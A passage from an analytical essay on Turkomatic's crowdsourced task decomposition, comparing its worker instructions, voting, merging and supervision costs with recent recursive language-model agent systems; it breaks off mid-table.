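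A Turkomatic worker was in much the same position as the agent with the poor tool list. Workers had no catalogue of what other people on Mechanical Turk could do, so they could rely only on any experience they had of other HITs.

ADaPT's rule of trying first and splitting only after a failure would avoid the guess, but it would be awkward with paid workers. Each failed attempt at a large task would cost $0.20, and somebody would have to recognise the failure. If nobody accepted the task, the job could go five days without an attempt to judge.

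### Training the decision and limiting the tree

Models can also learn when to split from the results of earlier splits. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, point out that most recursive systems use a model that nobody has trained to delegate. They trained one by trial and error, with a reward for each agent that depends on its own task and on the subtasks it hands out:

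**reward = success on its own task + λ × share of its direct subtasks that succeeded**

λ sets the weight of the second part. With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task but has half of its subtasks fail gets 1.2. An agent gains nothing just by creating more subtasks, because the formula uses the share that succeed, not the number. Gandhi and colleagues used λ = 0.4 for questions about long transcripts. For a crafting game they set it to zero, because the untrained model already delegated enough for training to begin.

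Turkomatic had no comparable link between pay and results. A worker who wrote a division received the same $0.20 whether the subtasks led to a good essay or to a stalled job. Paying a bonus when the subtasks succeeded would have given planners a reason to care about the results, but it could also have rewarded them for writing trivial subtasks, such as "Acquire a writing utensil or a computer," which would have earned its full share of the bonus. In the trained system, the reward for completing the larger task discourages trivial subtasks.

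Gandhi and colleagues report that the trained agents could solve harder problems than those in their training, delegating up to ten levels deep. The researchers still set a maximum depth. In the crafting game, it was six levels during training and twelve during evaluation, and each agent also had a limited number of steps.

Depth limits like this are common in the newer designs. The system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) stops at three levels by default to prevent unbounded growth. If each division produces three subtasks, that limit allows at most 40 tasks. The Turkomatic road trip exceeded that number.

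A depth limit doesn't settle what to do with a task that is still large at the bottom of the tree. In *EffGen* (2026), an agent that has reached the maximum depth must carry out the task itself. Turkomatic couldn't require this of workers, who were free to decline a HIT. With a depth limit and no change in price, some of its runaway trees would probably have starved instead, because no worker would have accepted the large tasks that remained.

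Other designs estimate a task's difficulty before anyone splits it. *EffGen* combines five weighted factors into a complexity score and allows a split only above a threshold. *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts* (2026) describes a similar threshold for mathematical problems, based on a model that predicts 30 features of a question, including the number of steps and the chance that a small model will fail. Such a score could make decisions about splitting more consistent than leaving them to a series of crowd workers, if the tasks resemble those used to develop the score.

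*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) addresses the missing size check more directly. Ehrlich and Blackman work for Voltropy, the company that makes the system. Before one of its sub-agents can pass work to another, it must state which part it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it keeps nothing, the program rejects the request and instructs it to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that every handover therefore reduces the work, so the chain must end even without a depth limit. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

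The guarantee is limited because the program relies on the agent's own description of what it is keeping. An agent could keep a tiny part each time and still create a very long chain. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent splits work into independent parallel tasks. In Turkomatic, the worker who divided a task kept none of it, so a strict version of the rule would have blocked every division. With the exemption for parallel tasks, a worker could have divided a road trip into parallel parts with no check on their size.

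## How well untrained workers wrote subtasks for others

Turkomatic's workers wrote instructions for each other, so a subtask of the right size would still fail if the next worker couldn't tell what to do. Each subtask had to describe something another person could do, include the information that person needed, and ask for something different from the task it came from. Kulkarni and colleagues saw workers miss each of these requirements, but they give only a handful of examples from informal trials, which show how subtasks went wrong better than how often.

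### Subtasks that nobody else could use

One plan had a worker "think about what to write" and then had another "write it down". Someone writing alone does both, but even in a serial division the program passes on only what the first worker submits, and this subtask didn't specify what to submit. "List five points the essay should make" would have covered the same step and given the next worker something to work from. A planner can catch this kind of mistake by asking what text each worker will hand in.

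A request for a list of department chairs produced a list of IKEA chairs. Somewhere in the tree, a subtask left out the context that showed "chairs" meant people. The tree had only five tasks, so if every division produced at least two subtasks, no worker was more than two divisions from the original request.

The worker who listed furniture may have followed the instructions exactly. *Clarity is a worthwhile quality*, a study that included a survey of 100 workers on another marketplace, CrowdFlower, describes workers attempting tasks they didn't fully understand. Workers are therefore likely to answer an unclear subtask, and the Turkomatic program had no way to detect that an answer was about the wrong thing.

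Copying the original request into every subtask would have prevented the furniture list, but it wouldn't have removed all doubt. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a worker asked to name the chair of a university's computer science department finds that the department has more than one. The paper sorts such uncertainties by whether the worker is unsure what to look for, how to look for it or what form the answer should take.

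In the road-trip job, workers had the list of landmarks compiled at least three times. Listing what there is to see is a sensible first step in planning part of a trip, but it repeats work already under way if someone elsewhere in the tree has started the same way. If a subtask repeats its own parent task, the branch is circular. Each extra list cost at least $0.25. The larger problem is probably that different people choose different landmarks, so one worker may plan the driving around places that another worker didn't consider when listing hotels.

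### Showing workers the whole tree

Kulkarni and colleagues tried to restore the missing context by showing each worker an indented view of the whole task tree, using colour to set the instructions apart. A worker given the word "chairs" could then find the original request higher on the page, and a planner could check whether someone else was already listing landmarks.

The view created a new problem, because a large tree also confused workers. If each of the road trip's 55 tasks took ten words to describe, the outline would run to 550 words and take more than two minutes to read. At the US minimum wage, that reading time alone is worth more than the $0.20 payment.

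A shorter outline might show only the tasks above the current one and the other items in each of those divisions. In a tree with three levels of three-way division, this would cut the outline from 40 tasks to ten. Workers could still see the original request, but they couldn't see duplicate work in distant branches, which was the problem in the road trip.

### Copying a good plan or a bad one

The better divisions had self-contained instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues also noticed that an eager worker had often set the pattern early and later workers had copied it. If so, the quality of a tree depended partly on who happened to take the first HITs.

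Copying can spread a poor plan just as easily, as Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues (2013), in *TaskGenies*, found when they compared four ways of getting plans from Mechanical Turk workers. They took ten items from people's to-do lists and had three workers plan each item under each procedure:

- **Parallel:** each worker planned alone.
- **Serial:** each worker received the previous worker's plan and improved it.
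- **Revising:** each worker wrote a complete plan, rated the earlier ones and then had a chance to revise.
- **Genies:** each worker first rated plans for other tasks, then wrote two steps, and only then saw steps by other people.

Every HIT paid $0.04. About a third of the plans from the first three procedures were spam or solved the wrong problem. Asked to plan "read the rest of the Hidden Reality", one worker split the sentence into individual words. Kokkalis and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times but still got such answers. With Genies, only a couple of plans had these faults, probably because workers had to look at some plans before they could write one.

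In the serial procedure, later workers conformed to what earlier workers had written. One worker divided the book into a few chapters per week, and the next workers refined this into "Read Chapter 1", "Read Chapter 2" and so on. One reader could follow that schedule, but it would be useless as a set of HITs for several workers.

The Genies plans also received significantly higher ratings than those from each of the other procedures. One of the paper's authors rated all the plans without knowing which procedure had produced each one. With a single judge and only 30 plans per procedure, the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. But quality changed a lot while the price stayed the same, so low pay can't be the only cause of bad plans.

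### Whether crowd-written plans help anyone

Kokkalis and colleagues also tested whether such plans were useful. They recruited 280 people, who each listed 20 things they hoped to do. One group received emails with plans written by Mechanical Turk workers, a second received emails encouraging them to make their own plans, and a third received neither. After a week, the people with crowd-written plans reported completing 47.1% of their tasks, compared with 40.0% in the second group and 37.8% in the third.

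A follow-up looked at which tasks benefited. The owners said whether each task was high-level or small and well defined, while Mechanical Turk workers judged whether it was vague and whether they would need more context to break it down:

| Kind of task | Completed with a crowd plan | Completed without | Difference in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | 44.3% of 341 | 29.7% of 381 | 14.6 | Yes |
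| Small and well defined | 44.9% of 639 | 39.6% of 712 | 5.3 | Narrowly not |
| Enough context given | 44.7% of 828 | 36.1% of 893 | 8.6 | Yes |
| More context needed | 44.7% of 152 | 36.5% of 200 | 8.2 | No |
| Not vague | 44.8% of 900 | 35.6% of 990 | 9.2 | Yes |
| Vague | 43.8% of 80 | 41.7% of 103 | 2.1 | No |

Kokkalis and colleagues conclude that plans work best when the planner needs little context. The table supports this only weakly. Tasks that needed more context gained almost as much as the others, and their gain may have missed statistical significance only because there were far fewer of them. The gain nearly disappears for vague tasks, but that comparison uses just 183 tasks.

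These results give some support to the idea that strangers can break down a task, especially a large one, but they are much weaker evidence that strangers can write subtasks for each other. Each plan went to the task's owner, who already knew what the task meant and could skip a silly step or fill in a missing one. Turkomatic workers lacked the background and the freedom to do this.

A later experiment with 39 people suggests that the completion rate is a loose measure of plan quality. Most of the plans came from a program that matched each new task to the most similar of 6,000 earlier tasks and reused the earlier plan. Some matches were absurd, such as "Practice accepting my feelings" with "Practice my French". People who received recycled plans still reported completing 56.2% of their tasks, compared with 43.1% for those who received no plans. No group received only encouraging emails,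 so the reminders may explain part of the gain.

### Giving planners a list of possible steps

Another way to help planners is to let them choose steps from a list. Kaur, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Better Action Plans for Writing Tasks via Vocabulary-Based Planning*, made a list of 18 basic writing operations, such as rewriting a sentence or adding a detail. They derived it by breaking down each change requested in 264 comments on documents until they found no smaller step worth listing.

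Mechanical Turk workers then left 768 comments on 32 weak Wikipedia articles. Another 145 workers wrote plans for dealing with the comments, some with the list and some without. Before starting, the planners skimmed the article and studied example plans.

Planners who used the list took 87 seconds per plan on average instead of 120, and wrote 2.5 steps instead of 2. Two of the authors examined a random sample of 200 comments and their plans. The share of steps that a worker with little or no knowledge of the topic could do was about 19 percentage points higher when planners had used the list.

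The list made it easier to write a step that another person could do, but it didn't supply the context. Some planners left a step as "Add a sentence here", while others explained what the sentence should be about. When another 300 workers ranked the plans for 100 of the comments, they mostly ranked the original comment below the plans, but they often preferred the free-form plan to the one from the list. Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unknown which kind would have led to better articles.

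Kaur and colleagues also tried the list with eight mentors commenting on interns' draft papers, but it saved no significant time. Many of the drafts were at an early stage, and the mentors wanted the interns to think about the content or structure before changing anything, but the list had no operation for this. A free-form plan could include "think about" steps, which made sense here because the same intern would do the thinking and the writing, whereas in Turkomatic they would have gone to two different people.

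Using a list of operations also returns part of the planning to the designer. Eighteen operations may cover most edits to an article, but the designer would have to work out a different list for road trips.

### Who pays for clear instructions and who gets the blame

Kulkarni and colleagues attributed much of the poor wording to how Mechanical Turk worked. Few other HITs asked workers to write instructions. The marketplace also paid by the task, so the flat $0.20 for a division underpaid anyone who took the time to write carefully.

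The times in the Wikipedia study give a rough idea of how far Turkomatic's pay fell short. Kaur and colleagues paid about $11 an hour, and at that rate a plan that takes 120 seconds to write costs $0.37. Those plans averaged two steps and each covered one small change to an existing article. Turkomatic offered $0.20 for splitting a whole essay or road trip into subtasks.

Workers also had little to lose from writing badly, because the HIT went out under the requester's name. On Turker Nation, a forum for Mechanical Turk workers, people blamed the requester for confusing wording that other workers had written. Nothing about an ordinary HIT would lead a worker to suspect that another worker had written it. If such complaints give a requester a reputation for confusing HITs, fewer people may accept the remaining tasks in the tree, including the clear ones.

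Requesters' instructions offer a baseline for judging the subtasks workers wrote. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, collected one HIT from each of 135 requesters on Mechanical Turk and had three workers rate each from a screenshot. The instructions averaged 4.10 out of 5 for vocabulary, logical order and how well they specified the data. That is better than the usual complaints about requesters suggest, although Wu and Quinn had removed obviously unanswerable HITs, and the raters didn't have to do the work. Rating a few dozen Turkomatic subtasks the same way would have shown whether workers wrote worse instructions than requesters or just had more chances to make mistakes in one job.

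In the sample, 77% of requesters didn't explain how they would decide whether to accept an answer. A Turkomatic planner could hardly have explained this, because the planner wrote the instructions but didn't control whether the next worker got paid.

One possible fix is to pay the next worker to improve the wording. In the system by Manam and Quinn, a worker who finds a HIT unclear can edit the instructions or post a question with a guess at the answer. The worker earns a bonus of $0.10 if the guess matches what the requester wanted and $0.05 if it is relevant but wrong. Depending on the version, the worker either waits up to three minutes for the requester to reply or continues as if the guess were right. The clarification then becomes part of the instructions for later workers unless the requester overrules it, in which case the system discards the results collected in the meantime. Manam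 and Quinn report better results than a naive baseline on short lookup tasks, such as finding a film's release date.

This would have been harder in Turkomatic, because a requester can say what they wanted from their own HIT but may not know what an anonymous planner meant by a subtask two levels down. A worker might also ask "What kind of chairs?", guess "furniture" without waiting for a reply, and so turn one person's misunderstanding into the official instructions for everyone else.

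### Repeating the trial when workers have language models

Language models would distort a repeat of the Turkomatic trials to an extent that depends on how many workers use them. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) measured such use in a different writing job in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They paid 161 people on Prolific, a research-oriented marketplace, to summarise scientific abstracts, and gave them no instructions about language models. They trained a classifier to detect the models' text, using summaries that people had written before such tools were common and summaries from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The classifier attributed 33% to 35% of the new summaries to a model, depending on the method of counting.

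In a second experiment with 720 workers, estimated model use was 27.6% without restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly told workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Politely asking workers to use their own words had no significant effect. Asking them afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught through impossible speed or leftover text from the ChatGPT page admitted it.

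Veselovsky and colleagues warn that these figures will soon be out of date. ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while they were writing the article, which weakens one of their best countermeasures. The share is probably higher now, at least for tasks that a model does well, such as dividing a request into steps.

Even the old figures would be a serious problem for a recursive system, because each job combines text from many people. The successful seven-task essay needed at least nine pieces of writing, counting its divisions and merges. If a different worker wrote each piece and each had a one-in-three chance of using a model, only about 3% of such essays would be entirely human work. If the chance were 15.9%, about 21% would be.

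The results might well look better than those of 2012. In the summary experiments, the texts that the classifier attributed to models kept more of the abstracts' important keywords. These texts were also more alike, so three workers asked for different plans might submit nearly identical ones, giving the voters little choice.

A replication could try to detect model-written plans in the same way, by training a classifier on older plans written by people. The more than 21,000 plans TaskGenies had produced by 2013 would be a good source if the records survive. Researchers could instead have people write subtasks in a supervised room without access to a model. That would test whether untrained people can write subtasks for each other, but not whether they would do it well as anonymous workers choosing among HITs that pay $0.20.

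## Merging the pieces and voting on quality

In Turkomatic, the worker who merged the pieces didn't need to have written any of them or planned how the task was divided. The planner left no note on how the pieces should fit together, and the merge worker couldn't ask the writers what they had meant.

### What a merge worker can repair

Suppose one piece of the visitors' guide lists the castle as closed on Mondays, while another recommends a Monday bus trip there. The merge worker has to notice the clash, find out which piece is right and rewrite the other. That could easily take more time than $0.20 pays for. A worker who keeps both sentences leaves the contradiction in the guide.

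Gaps are harder to notice because the merge worker can find them only by comparing the pieces with the request. If nobody covered places to stay, the worker would also have to write that part for the same $0.20. Differences in style are easy to see and do less harm, but fixing them means editing every paragraph. A worker who only pasted the pieces together in order earned just as much.

A merge worker also had no way to send a bad piece back to its writer, although a requester who was watching could reject it. If a contradiction survived a merge low in the tree, the next merge worker received it as part of a single text, with no sign that two people had disagreed.

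Kulkarni and colleagues report no separate measure of merge quality, and their published jobs provide little evidence about it. Only two of the five, the successful essay and the list of department chairs, seem to have reached a final merge.

### One verifier, then a vote

In the 2011 version, a single verifier checked each piece of work, and bad work still got through, possibly because the verifier lacked context. A verifier who can check a piece only against its own instructions can't tell when those instructions are wrong. For example, a verifier who saw only an instruction to list the chairs would have had good reason to approve a list of IKEA furniture.

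Kulkarni and colleagues tried one, two and three answers per step in the 2012 version, which used votes instead, and found that the extra answers didn't produce more successful decompositions. The trials were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. A conventional test needs about 80 jobs at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, but the unsupervised trial covered only a little over twenty kinds of request.

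One of the two reasons Kulkarni and colleagues give for the result is that voters preferred more detailed divisions, which added more points at which the job could fail. A voter comparing two plans can see which is longer and more thorough, but not which items another worker will misunderstand.

Such a preference can make voting harmful. Suppose half of all plans are good, and three workers each write one. All three plans are good in one job out of eight, and all three are bad in another one out of eight. The vote matters only in the other six. If voters pick a good plan from a mixed set 90% of the time, the winning plan is good in 80% of jobs. If they do so only 30% of the time, because the bad plans look more thorough, the figure falls to 35%. The requester would then do better to use the first plan that arrived, which is good half the time and costs less.

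The other reason is that workers who answer in parallel can't improve on one another's work. Three people may each write a plan with a different flaw, and voters can only pick one of the three. The handwriting workflow avoided this by having each reader start from the best version so far. Doing the same with plans carries its own risk, since later planners in the TaskGenies experiment mostly refined the first planner's approach.

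### How small error rates add up

Suppose a job has n steps, all of which have to be right, and each is right with probability p. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole job is right is

**pⁿ**

The table applies this to the sizes of three of the published trees, counting each task as one step:

| Chance that a step is right | 7 steps | 17 steps | 55 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
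| 90% | 48% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 97% | 81% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 93% | 84% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If workers get 97% of HITs right, which is good by most standards, a road trip with 55 steps would come out entirely right less than one time in five. For a 90% chance of success, workers could make only about one mistake in 500 steps. These figures are optimistic because they count each task once, when every divided task needs both a division and a merge.

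The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much adding detail to a plan lowers its chance of success. A plan with three items that nobody divides further takes five steps (one division, three solutions and one merge), while a plan with six such items takes eight. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the shorter plan succeeds 86% of the time and the longer one 78%. The longer plan can still be the better choice if its items are easy enough to raise the success rate above about 98.1% per step.

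Real workers' errors are not independent. A bad instruction near the top of the tree can spoil everything below it, so mistakes tend to cluster in the same jobs. This leaves more jobs free of mistakes than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. In the extreme case, where all 55 steps succeed or fail together, 97% of jobs would be free of mistakes. A job can also succeed despite some mistakes, because an essay can be good enough with a weak paragraph and a careful merge worker may leave out a false claim. The figures therefore show how fast errors can build up, but they don't predict Turkomatic's success rate.

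### When voting works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution by themselves could solve the puzzle with only five or six disks.

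Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to the model. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The program asked for the same move again and again until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a correct answer comes up with probability p and has only one wrong rival, its chance of winning is

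**1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)**

The effect of voting depends on whether p is above one half:

| Chance that one answer is right | Winner right, lead of 3 votes | Winner right, lead of 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 12% |

Adding votes makes the answer most voters favor nearly certain to win, even if that answer is wrong. When voters are right more than half the time, the gains are large. For the 55 steps at 97% accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes would raise the chance of a perfect job from 19% to 99.8%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a million steps at 97% accuracy would need a lead of only five votes for a 97% chance of success.

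Meyerson and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes. The model completed the puzzle without an error. This was one run of one puzzle, but a million consecutive correct steps are strong evidence that the method works under these conditions.

The conditions were very different from Turkomatic's. The program could count votes because two correct answers to the same step were identical. The steps also had to be small. If an answer contains 100 decisions and each is right 97% of the time, the whole answer is right less than 5% of the time, and two workers will almost never give the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each answer. By contrast, a paragraph about a castle contains dozens of small choices, most of which have no single right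 answer.

Voting also needs voters who don't all make the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. During the full puzzle, however, some steps were unusually hard for it, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To limit shared errors, the program threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Roughly one in ten answers beyond about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

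Turkomatic workers were more likely to share a misunderstanding, because it often came from the instructions. Three people who read "chairs" without any context could all think of furniture, and a vote among them would confirm the mistake.

Some leaf tasks would still suit this kind of voting. Three workers who look up the castle's opening hours should find the same ones, and a program could compare their answers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that divides a job by looking for pieces that someone can verify independently and that lead different agents to comparable outputs, so that a majority vote makes sense. Turkomatic did not instruct its planners to do this, and much of a guide or an essay would be hard to divide this way.

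### Voting on a division

The Hanoi result is about carrying out a plan, since the researchers supplied the strategy and defined each step in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this from planning, which they leave mostly to future work, but they did run a preliminary test of a recursive version in which models also write the plans and vote on them.

In that version, several agents each propose a way to split a problem into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining the answers. Other agents vote until one proposal has k votes. The program repeats this on each simpler problem until a problem can't be split or the tree reaches its depth limit. It then collects several combined answers and holds another vote.

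Meyerson and colleagues tested it on multiplying large numbers, again with GPT-4.1 mini and a depth limit of five. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. They raised the number of votes for every kind of step at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the votes on plans contributed.

It does show that voting on how to divide a task can be part of a system that works, at least for arithmetic. A plan for 47 × 36 might be to compute 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 and add the results. A voter can confirm from the plan alone that it will give the right answer if both parts are correct. Voters can't check an essay plan this way, because whether three sections will make a good essay depends on what people write in them.

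The rule for combining the answers would also have helped in Turkomatic. A planner who had to explain how the parts of a guide fit together might have noticed that two of them covered the same castle, and the merge worker would have had some guidance. A sentence such as "put the sights first and remove anything mentioned twice" would have taken little effort to write.

### The procedure with a language model in 2023

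An early replication of Turkomatic showed that language models can also take over all the workers' roles. It was part of *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which rebuilt several crowdsourcing workflows with language models in place of the crowd. The paper appeared in the case study track at CHI 2025.

One student rebuilt price-divide-solve with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and tried it on at least three inputs. Wu and colleagues judge the replication correct and its results better than those from a single prompt. Three or so inputs are enough to show that the loop can run with a model in every role, but far too few to estimate a success rate.

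In one merged text about a university, the mascot was both a Scot and an owl. Most likely, two separately written pieces named different mascots and the model kept both to avoid leaving anything out. A verifier reading either piece alone would have seen nothing wrong, so only the merge step could have caught the contradiction.

Across all the workflows they tried, Wu and colleagues found that the models could reproduce some of the crowd's abilities. Results varied with the skills each subtask needed and with how well the requester understood what the model could do, so writing good instructions still mattered. As a measure of what models can do, the paper is now mainly of historical interest, because text-davinci-003 is several generations old.

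### Merging and judging in newer systems

*ROMA* (2026) describes a system with almost the same loop as price-divide-solve. A component called the Aggregator merges the results. The planner's prompts call for subtasks that don't overlap and together cover the whole task, which should leave the Aggregator fewer duplicates and gaps to handle.

The Aggregator has a more demanding job than a Turkomatic merge worker. It has to check the pieces, combine them into the form that the parent task needs, such as a paragraph or a table, and shorten the result before passing it up the tree. Shortening limits how much text later steps have to handle, but it may remove a detail that turns out to matter. The system reduces this risk by storing intermediate notes, sources and data where later steps can use them.

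The developers tested the system on SEAL-0, a set of questions for which the evidence on the web conflicts. With the model GLM-4.6, it improved accuracy by 9.9% over Kimi-Researcher, a specialised research agent. On EQ-Bench, a test of long-form writing, the older model DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it ran inside the system with specially tuned prompts. These tests are closer to writing essays and visitors' guides than the Hanoi puzzle is, and the results suggest that recursive merging no longer has to produce contradictions such as a mascot of two species. The tests measure the whole system, so the Aggregator's share of the improvement is unclear. Kimi-Researcher also uses a different model, which could explain some of the difference on SEAL-0.

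In Gandhi and colleagues' system, the trained agent that divides a task also combines the answers, so the reason for each request is available during the merge. The agent can request answers in a particular format, such as a table of numbers, and write a short program to add them up. It also has an incentive to merge well because it is rewarded for completing its own task. Turkomatic could have offered each merge HIT to the worker who wrote the division, but that worker might have left the site before the pieces were ready.

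Training such agents requires judging the pieces they produce. In the crafting game, the program could check exactly whether an agent had made the right item. There was no perfect check for the subtasks in questions about long transcripts, so Gandhi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 mini, as the judge. Like Turkomatic's single verifier, this judge could be wrong, and its mistakes would train the agents to do the wrong thing.

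*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) treats judging as a skill a recursive agent must learn, alongside dividing and solving. The agent writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On a new task, it produces several candidate answers for parts of the tree, scores them against the rubric and passes the best one up. This selection raised the success rate further without more training. Turkomatic also chose among redundant answers, but its voters had no explicit criteria and were free to favour the most detailed plan.

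A rubric is useful only if better work gets higher scores. The same model writes the rubric and solves the task, so rewarding the rubric whenever the task scored well could teach the model to write easy criteria and then meet them, which would raise scores without improving the answers. The developers therefore train rubric writing with a signal that doesn't come from the task reward.

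## Repair by the requester and replacement by skilled workers

When every answer to a step was bad and voting couldn't help, the requester could intervene through Turkomatic's visual editor. The editor showed the tree as a live graph, in which the requester could edit any task, division or solution, or reject an answer and have the program post the HIT again.

### What an edit cancels

An edit can make other people's answers out of date. After each one, the program therefore cancelled:

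- the subtree below the edit, because those subtasks came from the old version;
- the solutions above it that used the old result;
- the later items in a serial division, because the workers on those items had seen the old answer.

Parallel items stayed in place because their workers never saw each other's answers. A spreadsheet recalculates similarly when someone changes a cell, but each recalculation in Turkomatic meant paying workers again and waiting for them.

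The seven-task essay from earlier could argue, for example, that a town should build a cycle path. One worker divides it into an introduction, an argument and a conclusion. Another divides the argument into three paragraphs, which workers write in parallel. With one worker per step, the essay takes sixteen HITs and costs $2.15 before fees. Just after the last merge comes in, the requester decides to change something.

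The table shows how many HITs the requester would have to buy again. The author calculated these figures by assuming that the requester writes the replacement text, that every cancelled task starts over with a pricing HIT, that the rules apply again at each level up the tree, and that the new workers make the same choices as the old ones. The middle column is for a first division that runs in series, and the last is for one that runs in parallel.

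| What the requester rewrites | Bought again, serial | Bought again, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The finished essay | 0 HITs | 0 HITs |
| The text of the conclusion | 1 HIT, $0.20 | 1 HIT, $0.20 |
| The text of one argument paragraph | 4 HITs, $0.65 | 2 HITs, $0.40 |
| The instructions for that paragraph | 6 HITs, $0.90 | 4 HITs, $0.65 |
| The list of three paragraphs | 10 HITs, $1.40 | 8 HITs, $1.15 |
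| The text of the introduction | 12 HITs, $1.65 | 1 HIT, $0.20 |
| The first list (introduction, argument, conclusion) | 14 HITs, $1.90 | 14 HITs, $1.90 |

Changing the essay's introduction is expensive because the work is serial. The workers who planned the argument and wrote the paragraphs and conclusion had all read the introduction, so changing it cancels every HIT except the four that priced the essay, divided it, priced the introduction and wrote it. With three answers per step and one vote on each set, the same change costs $4.80.

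The cancellation rules do not depend on how much an edit matters, so correcting a spelling mistake in the introduction cancels as much work as reversing its argument. A sensible requester would correct spelling in the finished essay, where an edit cancels nothing. For moderate changes, the program could have paid another worker $0.05 to check whether the later answers still fitted.

Early edits are much cheaper. If the requester rewrites the first list as soon as it arrives, nobody has started on its items, so no work has to be paid for twice. But the program posts the subtasks without waiting for approval, so the requester has to be watching when the list arrives, which could be at any hour.

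Some of the cancelled work is also good. The worker who wrote the conclusion followed the instructions, and it would be unfair to withhold the $0.20 because somebody else's introduction was poor, so the requester should expect to pay for both the old conclusion and the new one.

### The supervised jobs

Kulkarni and colleagues tested two ways of improving on an unsupervised crowd, using three requests: a list of department chairs, an essay and a blog. In one condition, five graduate students experienced with Mechanical Turk replaced the crowd. In the other, ordinary workers did the jobs while a requester monitored them and stepped in when something went wrong. The requester also seeded these jobs by writing the first division instead of leaving it to a worker.

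| Request | Five graduate students | Ordinary workers with a requester |
|---|---|---|
| List of department chairs | Completed without intervention | Completed with 3 interventions |
| Essay | Completed without intervention | Completed with 4 interventions |
| Blog | Completed with 1 intervention | "Requester termination" |

Both conditions did better than the crowd alone, which failed at most jobs. The students finished three different jobs with one correction in total, the clearest sign that price-divide-solve can work as a procedure when the people are suitable.

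The reason the students were suitable is less clear. Graduate students know what a department chair is and have written many essays, so the requests were familiar to them. There were also only five students, so if their essay took sixteen HITs, at least one of them did four or more and could remember the original request while working on a piece of it. The students may have succeeded partly because they needed the written instructions less than strangers did. Giving each HIT to a different student would have been a fairer test of skill.

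In the monitored essay, requesters rejected work and had it reissued, but they didn't edit any solutions, so the workers wrote the text. While the job ran, the requesters mostly contributed by recognising work that wasn't good enough.

A requester's interventions can contribute a lot. Suppose each of the nine pieces of writing in a seven-task essay is good 80% of the time. Without supervision, all nine are good in only 13% of jobs. If the requester rejects every bad piece as it arrives, and the program reposts the HIT until a good one comes in, the job always succeeds, after an average of 2.25 rejections. This calculation assumes that the requester never misjudges a piece and is always available to judge it, but it still makes it plausible that three or four interventions could rescue a job that would otherwise have failed.

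However, the number of interventions doesn't measure the requester's effort. Rejecting a paragraph takes a click once the requester has read it, while rewriting a plan might take ten minutes. A requester who intervenes three times may also have read thirty other answers and found nothing wrong.

### Two accounts of the same results

The 2011 and 2012 papers differ on what produced these results. In the 2011 table, Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the results of the jobs with three and four interventions to seeding. They list the blog under requester intervention, with the outcome "Failed to complete". In 2012 they describe all three jobs as monitored by a requester and write that all the monitored workflows were executed correctly.

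Both papers appear to describe the same runs, since their numbers match. If so, the blog's "requester termination" was a failure, and two of the three supervised jobs were finished. "Executed correctly" may mean only that the program ran the workflow as the requester had set it up. That reading would remove the contradiction but make the claim much weaker, since a program can run a workflow correctly without producing a blog.

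If the runs are the same, they probably also used the older ten-minute question. Comparing them with the unsupervised jobs in the 2012 paper would then mix the effect of supervision with the effect of a different question.

The disagreement over seeding matters more because seeding takes a requester a few minutes at the start, while monitoring can go on for days. A seed prevents a snap judgment on the original request and replaces the division in which a mistake does the most damage. It also shows workers a sound plan, and they tended to copy whatever pattern they found. If most of the improvement came from the seed, a requester could get it with a few minutes' work, but if it came from the monitoring, every job needs a supervisor. Kulkarni and colleagues combined the two, so their results don't show which mattered more. To find out, they would have needed at least one set of jobs with only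 a seed and another with only monitoring, and many more than three requests.

### What supervision costs

Kulkarni and colleagues didn't measure how long the requesters spent on these jobs. Two of them, Kulkarni and Hartmann, also worked with Dow and colleagues on *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, a study for the same 2012 conference that did record a supervisor's time. It tested whether feedback improves writing on Mechanical Turk. The researchers paid workers $1.50 to review six products the workers owned, and assigned each worker in rotation to one of three groups. One group got no feedback, another judged each of their own reviews against a checklist, and a third received comments from an expert while they were still working. The second and third groups could revise their reviews.

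The expert rated the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group they came from. The ratings below are for the versions that workers wrote before any revision:

| Feedback | Average rating | Workers who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 47% |
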